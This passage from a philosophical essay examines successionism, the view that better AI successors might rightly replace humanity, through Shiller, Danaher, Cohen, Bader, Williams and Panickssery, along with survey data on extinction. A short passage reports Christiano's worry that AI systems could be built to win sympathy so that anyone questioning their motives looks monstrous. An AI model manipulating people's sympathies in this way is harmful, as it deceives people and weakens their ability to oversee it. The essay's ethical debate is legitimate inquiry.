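This distinction points to a gap in Shiller's argument. His conclusion rests on how well the successors would live, but once humans were gone, the successors would decide who came next. If the first generation lived very well but cared nothing for the welfare of those it created, later generations might have terrible lives. Shiller can answer this because he assumes that people could make their creations caring and wise. But that answer means the successors' characters matter as much as their well-being.

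People who welcome AI successors often think of them as children. Christiano suggests that thinking of them as companies would be just as accurate, in which case the future might belong to an automated PepsiCo, spread across the galaxies and still pursuing something like profit. He also expects that engineers will be able to make AI systems very good at winning sympathy, so that anyone who questioned the automated PepsiCo's motives would look like a monster.

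Christiano's own best candidate for a good successor is a civilisation with an origin like ours. People would simulate the Earth over and over until evolution produced a civilisation at nearly their own stage, and then give that civilisation control. If its members came from the same range of possibilities as humans, Christiano thinks they would be particularly likely to be good successors, because people would have no reason to think themselves better. He would still test them first, and give them control only if they would be willing to hand over their own world in the same position. Under that rule, generous civilisations would exchange places and ruthless ones would gain nothing.

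Christiano admits that the scheme is insane, and no present AI system comes from anything like it. But he uses origins more carefully than the same-process argument does, because he treats a shared origin as a reason to be hopeful about these beings and would still test them, since it might not have made them good.

He concludes that people should prefer an AI that does what they want even if they know how to build one that would probably be a good successor. With the first kind of AI, humans can keep thinking and hand over the universe later if that turns out to be right, but they cannot reverse the decision once they have handed it over.

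### Artificial offspring

The legal scholar John Danaher argues in *Why we should create artificial offspring* that creating such offspring would make present lives more meaningful. He builds on the philosopher Samuel Scheffler's idea of a "collective afterlife", meaning the lives of others after one's own death. Scheffler imagines that you will live a full life, but that a catastrophe will destroy all human life thirty days after you die. He expects that knowing this would make much of what you do seem pointless, such as looking for a cure for cancer that nobody would live to use. In a second case, everyone becomes infertile. Scheffler thinks people would despair at this too, though it would not shorten the life of anyone they loved.

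Danaher's argument has five steps:

1. The collective afterlife is an important source of meaning in people's lives.
2. People have reason to pursue projects that are more likely to secure whatever gives their lives meaning.
3. So they have reason to pursue projects that make a collective afterlife more likely.
4. Artificial offspring are more likely than biological offspring to provide a suitable one.
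5. So people have reason to create artificial offspring.

Scheffler has humans in mind, but Danaher thinks "human-like beings" would do, as long as they shared enough of our values to continue our work in science, art and morality. They would be hardier than people, and could survive long journeys to other stars because they would not need air or food. They might learn of danger from some internal warning instead of pain, and no woman would have to carry or give birth to them. But Danaher does not want them to be vastly more intelligent than humans, because they might then lose interest in human projects.

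He is less worried than others about whether these offspring would be conscious. He points out that nobody can observe another person's experiences either. People infer them from behaviour and from comparison with themselves, and he would apply the same standard to machines. But the comparison is stronger for other people, who have similar brains and histories. Behaviour is also weaker evidence of experience when it is copied. A system that has learned to write from millions of human descriptions of grief can describe grief movingly whether or not it has ever felt any.

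If Danaher's argument works, it gives people a reason to create successors, but not a reason to replace themselves. He says so himself, since he allows for "two parallel tracks" into the future and is not asking people to close the biological one. His third step even counts against closing it. To take invented figures, let the biological line have a 60% chance of lasting another ten thousand years and the artificial line an 80% chance. If their fates are independent, the chance that at least one survives is:

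$$1 - (0.4 \times 0.2) = 0.92$$

Giving up the biological line would reduce that chance from 92% to 80%. The calculation would change if the artificial line threatened the biological one, or if the two competed for resources that one of them needed to survive. Danaher acknowledges both dangers and asks only that people proceed gradually and carefully.

He also repeats Scheffler's first thought experiment with artificial beings in place of humans. He believes you would be dismayed in much the same way if a disaster were going to wipe out a generation of human-like machines thirty days after your death. Perhaps you would, but that shows only that people could care about such machines. A woman with two brothers would grieve if either died, but this does not mean that one could take the other's place.

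In *Why Should We Build Artificial People?*, Balistreri (2024) accepts that intelligent machines and humans might live together peacefully, but argues that making machines with full moral standing may be less desirable than it first appears. Shiller's reasoning adds to the difficulty, because if such machines had strong claims on resources, each new one would make it harder for humans to justify keeping those resources for themselves.

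Creating successors would not compete with keeping humans if humans were going to die out whatever anyone decided. Lavazza and Vilaça (2024), in *Ways of Addressing Human Extinction*, consider an Earth that has become completely uninhabitable for carbon-based life. They propose that people could make silicon-based successors with human-like cognition. Someone could think these successors worth making without believing that better lives should replace ours.

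## What may be lost even if the successor is better

Suppose a successor would be conscious, its lives would go better than human ones, and its world would contain more value in total. A person could accept all of this and still refuse to exchange humanity for it. Similarly, a family may refuse to swap their house for the slightly better one next door, and nobody thinks they have misjudged which house is better.

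### Keeping what already exists

In *Rescuing conservatism*, the Oxford philosopher and Marxist G. A. Cohen (2011) defends a bias in favour of keeping what is valuable, even when something more valuable could replace it. Harry (2007) recommends an earlier version of the paper in a blog post, *The Truth in Conservatism*.

Some things matter to a person because of their history together. Cohen's example is a worn eraser that he had used for decades and did not want to exchange for a new one. Other valuable things are worth keeping for their own sake, even if something slightly better could replace them. If the directors of a gallery burned a good landscape to make room for a slightly better one, they would be valuing only the beauty of the first painting and not the painting itself. Cohen also thinks that people should accept some things as given instead of trying to improve everything. Parents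 show something like this attitude when they love their child as she is.

In *Finding Oneself in the Other*, a review of the book that reprints the paper, Bader (2013) says that Cohen is mostly concerned with valuing things as particulars. Cohen would object that Shiller treats human beings as containers for well-being, which people may discard once better ones are available.

The bias has limits. Let *x* be the value that an existing thing has in itself, *y* the value of its possible replacement, and Δ(*x*) the extra weight that the existing thing gets for being there already. In Bader's statement of the rule, people should replace the thing only if:

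$$y - x > \Delta(x)$$

Suppose, using invented figures, that the human world is worth 100 and gets an extra 30, for a total of 130. People should then keep it if the successor's world would be worth 120, but give it up if the successor's would be worth 200.

Cohen does not say how large the extra weight is, and in a passage that Harry quotes, he asks readers not to expect him to. The size matters because successionists expect the successor to be much better than humans. In the earlier example of ten human lives and fifty artificial ones, the totals were 60 and 450. The extra weight would have to be at least 390 to save the humans, which is six and a half times what their lives are worth in themselves, and a bias that large is close to refusing to compare the two groups at all.

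It is also unclear what the bias would protect. Everyone now alive will be dead in about 120 years whatever people decide, and the gradual decline Shiller describes would not kill any of them sooner. So the particular thing worth keeping has to be something that outlasts individuals, such as the human species, a language or a city. Shiller's offer to keep a token number of humans in small communities would preserve the species. But a village of two hundred people could not keep several thousand languages in use, and it would struggle to sustain art forms that need many people, such as opera.

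### When the newcomer has arrived

Bader objects that once people have made the replacement, it too will exist and deserve extra weight. Before the exchange, people compare losing 130 with gaining 120, so they should refuse. Afterwards, the successor's world counts for 150 because of its extra weight, and whoever is left should be glad that the exchange happened. Cohen could answer that the successor gets this weight only because people decided to create it, so the weight cannot count in favour of that decision. Bader replies that this might exclude the extra weight from the comparison beforehand, but that nothing seems to exclude it afterwards.

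This is odd, but it may not defeat the rule, since people are often glad of results that nobody should have brought about. It is more troubling that the rule can favor keeping a mistake. Suppose again that the human world is worth 100, that whatever already exists gets an extra 30, and that engineers could build a successor worth 125 or one worth 140. Only the better successor improves on the human world by more than 30, so only that one should replace it. But if an impatient company builds the worse one first, the better one would be an improvement of only 15, and under the rule people should keep the worse one. Anyone who accepts Cohen's rule therefore has a strong reason not to rush, because once a mediocre successor exists, the rule gives people a reason to keep it.

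Humanity also includes much that is bad, and Bader asks whether existing evils attract the opposite bias. If they do, a person could make things steadily worse while thinking they were improving. Suppose that a cruel institution worth −10 counts as −15 because it already exists. Replacing it with one worth −12 looks like progress. But the new one counts as −17 once it exists, so replacing it with one worth −14 looks like progress too. To avoid this, Cohen would have to hold that the bias applies only to good things, and explain why.

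Bader thinks the trouble comes from trying to protect existing things by giving them more value. He suggests that they may instead have a status that people must respect. For example, a host must not ask a dinner guest to leave because someone wittier has arrived, and he does not need to calculate how much extra value she has for arriving first. If humanity had such a status, a much better successor would not automatically be entitled to replace it. But a status strong enough to rule out every improvement would also prevent a city from replacing its slums, so it would need exceptions, and someone would have to decide whether replacing humanity was one of them.

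Philosophers also disagree about why existing things should get special treatment. *Cohen-Conservatism revisited* (2008), a blog post about a workshop that Cohen attended, reports a suggestion that the reason might be a thing's actual existence or its historical connection to us. A passing alien would have grounds to preserve humanity in the first case but not the second.

Sass (2021), in *Value Conservatism and its Challenge to Consequentialism*, points out that someone who only wants the best outcome can explain many of Cohen's cases by treating historical significance as a source of value. People have lived in Damascus for thousands of years, and a perfect copy would lack that history. A successor might build finer cities, but they would lack it too. On this account, though, the value of history is added to all other value, so enough happiness elsewhere could outweigh it.

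*Conservatism and Justified Attachment* (Quigley 2024) offers a psychological explanation: people become attached to valuable things that are part of their lives, and even to fairly neutral ones, and losing them hurts. This explains the eraser very well. But the pain of loss would stop being a reason to keep humanity once humans were gone, because nobody would be left to feel it unless the successor had grown fond of them. It would matter most during the decline, for the people who had to watch.

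*Warrants to conserve* (2021) avoids any bias towards the status quo by arguing that certain properties of a thing directly warrant conserving it. *Conservatism Reconsidered* concludes that Cohen's examples do not favour his view over more ordinary views, although a further example might favour it for someone who already shares his attitude. Reluctance to replace an existing thing with a better one is common, but there is no agreed theory of it, and most of the proposed theories allow a sufficiently good replacement.

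### The forest successionist

In 2026 a critic of successionism applied the idea of replacement to a forest, a simpler case than humanity. In the critic's story, a stranger meets a man walking in a forest and offers him a much "forestier" one, with plastic plants and drones for birds. The man says he likes real plants. When the stranger asks what he likes about them, he mentions their smell, their variety, the insects that live in them and their rustle in the wind. The stranger promises plastic plants with more of each, and tells the man he is robbing future generations by refusing.

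The walker can't list everything he likes about forests, so someone who increases only the qualities he named may destroy others he would miss. The critic thinks the same is true of love and happiness, which people understand even less well than forests.

Some readers took the stranger's side. One found him so clearly right that they could hardly imagine an opposing view, except that nobody should ever change a forest. Another complained that the story was unfair because the replacement was plastic, and pointed out that most American forests are already badly damaged. Loggers have cut 96% of the old redwood forest on the West Coast, and an invasive fungus has nearly wiped out the American chestnut. The reader argued that people who regret this should welcome a change that brought back larger trees and more animals. The reader also described a forest better than any natural one, with trees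 the size of redwoods that grew handholds for climbers, peaches and walnuts to eat, mushrooms that glowed at night, no ticks, and bears that never attacked anyone.

A thing can be far from its best, and people may then improve it. Cohen's rule allows this, because a ruined wood may be worth so little that almost any restoration is a large gain. Someone who replants chestnuts helps the same wood recover, and people who cure malaria or make prisons less cruel do something similar for humanity. But Shiller's proposal is closer to letting humanity die out by having no more children, and using its resources for successors who would be better off.

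The reader would also not want the marvellous forest to replace every forest on Earth, because variety is valuable too. Replacing humanity would be like replacing every ordinary forest, since no humans would be left.

### Speciesism

A preference for humans may look like prejudice. Larry Page of Google accused Elon Musk of this during an argument about AI that most accounts date to 2015. Musk was worried that machines might destroy humanity, and Page called him a "speciesist" for treating silicon-based minds as inferior to carbon-based ones. By Musk's account, he replied that yes, he was pro-human.

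The psychologist Richard Ryder coined the word "speciesism" in 1970 in arguments about animal experiments, and the philosopher Peter Singer made it famous in *Animal Liberation* (1975). Singer uses it to mean a bias towards the interests of one's own species and against the interests of others. He holds that equal interests deserve equal weight, so a pig's pain matters as much as a baby's if it is equally bad. He also thinks it is usually worse to kill a being that has plans for its future than one that has none, so he does not consider all lives equally valuable.

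Musk's worry was not speciesist in Singer's sense, because a person can want machines not to kill him without caring any less about their pain, and a machine that feels nothing has no interests to ignore. It would be speciesist to know that a machine was suffering and do nothing because it was a machine.

In *Practical Ethics*, Singer also considered whether animals such as hens are replaceable. If a farmer painlessly kills a contented hen and raises an equally contented one, the amount of enjoyment in the world stays the same. He thought people were not replaceable in this way, because a person wants to go on living and killing her defeats that wish. This argument applies to everyone alive now but not to people who haven't been conceived yet, so someone could avoid speciesism entirely and still let humanity dwindle.

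Bernard Williams defended the preference for humans in his essay "The Human Prejudice". He held that humans are important to humans, but not that they are important to the universe, since he thought the universe has no point of view from which anything could be important. He argued that people can openly give "it's a human being" as a reason without adding anything to it. Someone who pulls a stranger out of a river, for example, does not need to justify the rescue by the stranger's talents. Racists, by contrast, usually feel that they have to add a further claim, such as that the people they despise are stupid or dangerous, and that claim is false.

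Williams then imagines wise and well-meaning aliens who study humanity carefully and decide that things would go better without it. He thinks the right question to ask any human who agreed to help them is "Which side are you on?"

This question is less decisive than it sounds. Belonging to a group gives a person some reason to stand by it, but other reasons can outweigh that one. People have asked the question in unjust wars, and a German who helped the Allies in 1943 had a good answer, because his own government was murdering people. Shiller's main charge against humanity is that other lives could be better than human ones, which is a much less obvious reason to desert one's own side.

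### Like one's own family

Nina Panickssery (2025), in *why i am not a successionist*, objects to successionism because she prefers her own kind, a preference she compares to the one she has for her family. She would not kill or sterilise her relatives so that smarter, kinder and happier people could take their place. She complains that successionists deny this kind of preference altogether. She does not try to show that humans are objectively special, and she agrees that it would be hard to justify a definition of value that required a biological body.

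She accepts humanity changing very gradually, if each generation gives rise to the next and endorses it. She contrasts this with a story in which chimpanzees raise llamas for meat. The llamas become intelligent and morally good, peacefully sterilise the chimpanzees and take over the planet. Though the llamas are good, they are not the chimpanzees' children. She might even accept a computer simulation that ran her family's future evolution at enormous speed, as long as everyone in it lived a full life. That condition matters to her because she values her children for themselves, not just for the grandchildren they may have.

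Panickssery calls her preference for humans biologically hardwired. A reader answered that people also have an inborn urge to hurt anyone who vigorously opposes them, and that decent people work hard to resist it. Another reader thought this was a bad comparison, because the urge to hurt people undermines our other aims, while a preference for humans doesn't have to. The first reader disagreed, arguing that someone who wants as much joy as possible, in as many kinds of mind as possible, gives up part of that aim by leaving no room for conscious machines.

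The first reader is right that people should not approve of a preference merely because they were born with it. Most people still approve of loving their families after thinking about it, partly because they can imagine how bleak life would be if parents felt no more for their own children than for anyone else's. Many would also approve of caring for humanity, but they would have to think about it first.

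Shiller again compares such attachment to prejudice about race and sex. He adds that it helps explain why people care so little about other animals.

The comparison with racism is fair to someone who would ignore a machine's suffering because the machine was not human, but less fair to someone who only declines to build the machine. People lose jobs, homes or their lives because of racism, whereas nobody is shut out when people decide not to create a successor.

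Shiller's comparison with someone who wants his own race to continue is harder to answer. Suppose a man is sad because people of his colour keep marrying people of other colours, and in 500 years nobody will look like him. Most people would not think much of his regret, and it resembles regret at the end of humanity. But the man loses only a complexion. In 500 years his descendants may well be alive, perhaps speaking his language and singing his songs. The loss is greater when a language dies out, and nobody thinks a Cornish speaker is a bigot for minding it. So the comparison is strong against someone who values humans only for their DNA, but weak against someone who values the life that people share, including the ways they bring up children, mourn their dead and tease each other.

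Even reasonable partiality has limits. A father may pay for his daughter's piano lessons and not for a stranger's, but he may not poison the stranger to get his daughter into a conservatoire. He also can't expect other people to prefer his daughter to theirs. Panickssery makes the same point about her own family, and hopes that people can agree on a right to prefer their own. All humans could share a preference for humanity because they belong to it, but a successor that already existed would not be part of that agreement.

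A non-human successor might in time win the same affection, since people love adopted children and many love their dogs. One of Panickssery's readers would want to meet any successor first, to see whether it gave them the joy of watching a young human play and learn. If it did, that would be a reason to make room for it alongside humans, much as a couple who adopt a child usually keep the children they already have.

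Another reader suggested sharing the universe, so that people who want an ordinary human future could have everything within a billion light years and those who want the greatest total value could have the rest. Panickssery replied that ordinary people would not want to risk everything they care about to give the others a small chance of their utopia. The division would satisfy both groups only if someone could guarantee that neither would cross the border.

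### Earlier and later people

Samuel Scheffler's stories about a doomed or infertile humanity suggest that people now alive have a stake in those who come later. Danaher points out that in the doomsday story you still live a full life, so a change in your own experiences can't be what upsets you. You are upset partly because you want the things you care about to continue. Danaher also infers from the infertility story that people must care about strangers, since nobody's friends or relatives die early in it. Believing in future generations would not be enough either. Scheffler imagines a pill that would give people that belief falsely, and nobody offered it would think it solved the problem.

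Whether a successor could take the place of these later people depends on the project. A machine could finish a mathematician's proof and be glad of it, but it would have no use for a cure for cancer. A comic novel about a Lisbon landlady might mean something to a successor if it had learned to care about landladies. Danaher argues that the pursuit of knowledge, art and the relief of suffering do not require a biological body, but Scheffler thinks that many human values make sense only for creatures who are vulnerable. For example, it is hard to see how anyone could be brave if nothing could harm them. Danaher replies that artificial offspring could still have accidents, suffer attacks or run out of power.

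Danaher worries that much more intelligent offspring might lose interest in human projects. This is awkward for successionists who expect the successor to be as far above humans as humans are above sea snails. Such a successor might find cancer research, string quartets and all of human mathematics about as interesting as people find the daily activities of a snail.

The philosopher Mark Johnston objects that Scheffler's view makes life resemble a Ponzi scheme, because each generation needs another to follow it and some generation has to be the last. This is a good reason not to think that the whole worth of a life depends on what comes after it. Someone who nursed plague victims in 1349 did something worthwhile even if nobody is alive in 2349. But the objection doesn't rule out the more modest claim that some projects are worth less if nobody continues them, and for those projects a later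 end is better than an earlier one.

The dead may also have a stake in whether humanity continues. In *Human Extinction and Our Obligations to the Past* (2020), the philosophers Patrick Kaczmarek and S. J. Beard consider a case where everyone alive agrees to bring about human extinction. They argue that even then, extinction would wrong earlier people who gave up their comfort, and sometimes their lives, for the good of posterity, because it would make those sacrifices less worthwhile.

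Much depends on how much the sacrifice has already achieved. Women went to prison so that later women could vote, and hundreds of millions have voted since. Extinction would not undo that, though it would end any further benefit. The living also don't have to honour everything the dead wanted. Many soldiers died to enlarge empires, and their descendants were right to give those empires up. So the obligation, if it exists, is one reason among others and probably not a very strong one.

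A successor could inherit part of what earlier people left. Those who suffered for freedom of thought might be content for free-thinking machines to enjoy it. But most people who made sacrifices for the future would probably have said they were doing it for their children. If a woman leaves her farm to her grandchildren, an executor who gives it to a more deserving family has not carried out her will.

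### How the change comes about

People can bring about a good outcome in a wrong way. St Petersburg is a beautiful city, but many conscripted labourers died building it. Similarly, a successor's world might be excellent even if the transition to it was a crime. Killing people to make room for a successor would wrong them, and so would sterilising them, even if it were done peacefully.

Consent can make a difference, but only for the person who gives it. If every household in a street except one agrees to sell to a developer, the developer still has no right to knock down the last house. Governments sometimes force such sales, for a railway perhaps, but they pay the owner, who moves somewhere else, whereas people who did not want humanity to end would have nowhere else to go.

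Shiller's gradual decline avoids the problem, since it uses no force and leaves anyone who wants natural children free to have them. But if people really are free to have children, replacement is very hard to complete. Suppose that 99% of the world's 8 billion people have no biological children, while the remaining 1% have three for each couple, and so do their descendants. If they have enough land, these 80 million people will increase by half in every generation and will number 8 billion again after:

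$$\frac{\ln 100}{\ln 1.5} \approx 11.4\ \text{generations}$$

If a generation is 25 years, this takes less than 300 years. Humanity would die out only if almost nobody in any generation changed their mind. Anyone determined to finish the replacement would eventually have to stop somebody from having children, which Shiller rules out.

Humans could also come under pressure without anyone using force. One of Panickssery's readers thought it plausible that most humans would eventually see having an unenhanced child as child abuse. If they did, a law against it might soon follow. Or artificial creatures might, without stealing anything, bid up the price of land until few humans could afford to raise a family. People who gave up having children for that reason arguably would not have consented, just as a tenant who leaves because his rent has doubled has hardly chosen to go.

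Even a free and gradual decline would be hard on people who wanted no part in it. If nearly everyone else stopped having children, those people would have fewer potential spouses and perhaps nobody to perform surgery. This might not wrong them, since nobody has a duty to provide them with neighbours. But Shiller's principle applies only when the burden on existing people is comparatively small, so it matters whether the artificial creatures would be willing to run the hospitals.

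Extinction would also be permanent, or nearly so. Irreversible changes can be right, as the eradication of smallpox was, but health workers knew what smallpox was like, and nobody can know a civilisation that well before it begins. If the successors kept a record of human DNA, they might one day make new humans. Those humans would belong to the species, but they would learn to talk from machines without ever having met a human adult, so most of what Cohen wanted people to cherish would still be lost.

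A permanent change also gives the people who start it unusual power over everyone else. If a town builds an ugly library, the next council can pull it down. But a small group that began to replace humanity would be making an irreversible decision for billions of people, many of whom would have refused, and for children who had no say.

### What people thought in 2019

*The Psychology of Existential Risk* (2019), by Stefan Schubert, Lucius Caviola and Nadira Faber, reports experiments on how ordinary people judge extinction, with 2,507 participants in Britain and the United States. In the main design, participants ranked three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of humanity, and one that kills everyone. Most ranked them in that order, from best to worst. The researchers then asked which difference was greater, the one between no catastrophe and 80% dying or the one between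 80% and everyone dying.

Parfit devised a similar example with a war that killed 99% of people. He thought the difference between this war and one that killed everyone was much greater than the difference between peace and this war, because only extinction would end all that humanity might still achieve. Fewer than a quarter of the participants who read the basic version agreed with him. Nearly half agreed when the catastrophe made people infertile without killing them, and nearly half did when the question was about zebras. About three-quarters agreed when they were told that humanity, if it survived, would have a very long future that was better than the present in every way.

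The infertility version is the closest to Shiller's gradual decline. The researchers concluded that people who imagine a catastrophe mostly think about the immediate deaths and suffering, and that more of them notice what extinction itself would take away when nobody dies early. So the end of humanity can still seem harmful even if nobody is killed.

The last result suggests that people care a great deal about how good the future will be, which could encourage a successionist. But the researchers asked participants about a wonderful future for humans, not for a successor. They also ran the study before chatbots had given most people any reason to think about a successor.

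Panickssery and a reader disagreed about what people would say if asked directly about AI. The reader guessed that no outcome would appeal to more than half the population. Panickssery thought it highly likely that most humans would not want AI to replace humanity in the foreseeable future. Neither cited a survey. Researchers could find out by giving different groups the infertility story with different endings. In one, nothing comes after the last humans. In another, conscious machines with excellent lives take over. In a third, the same machines live alongside people who can still have children. The answers would show how many people's wishes replacement would override, though not whether it was right.
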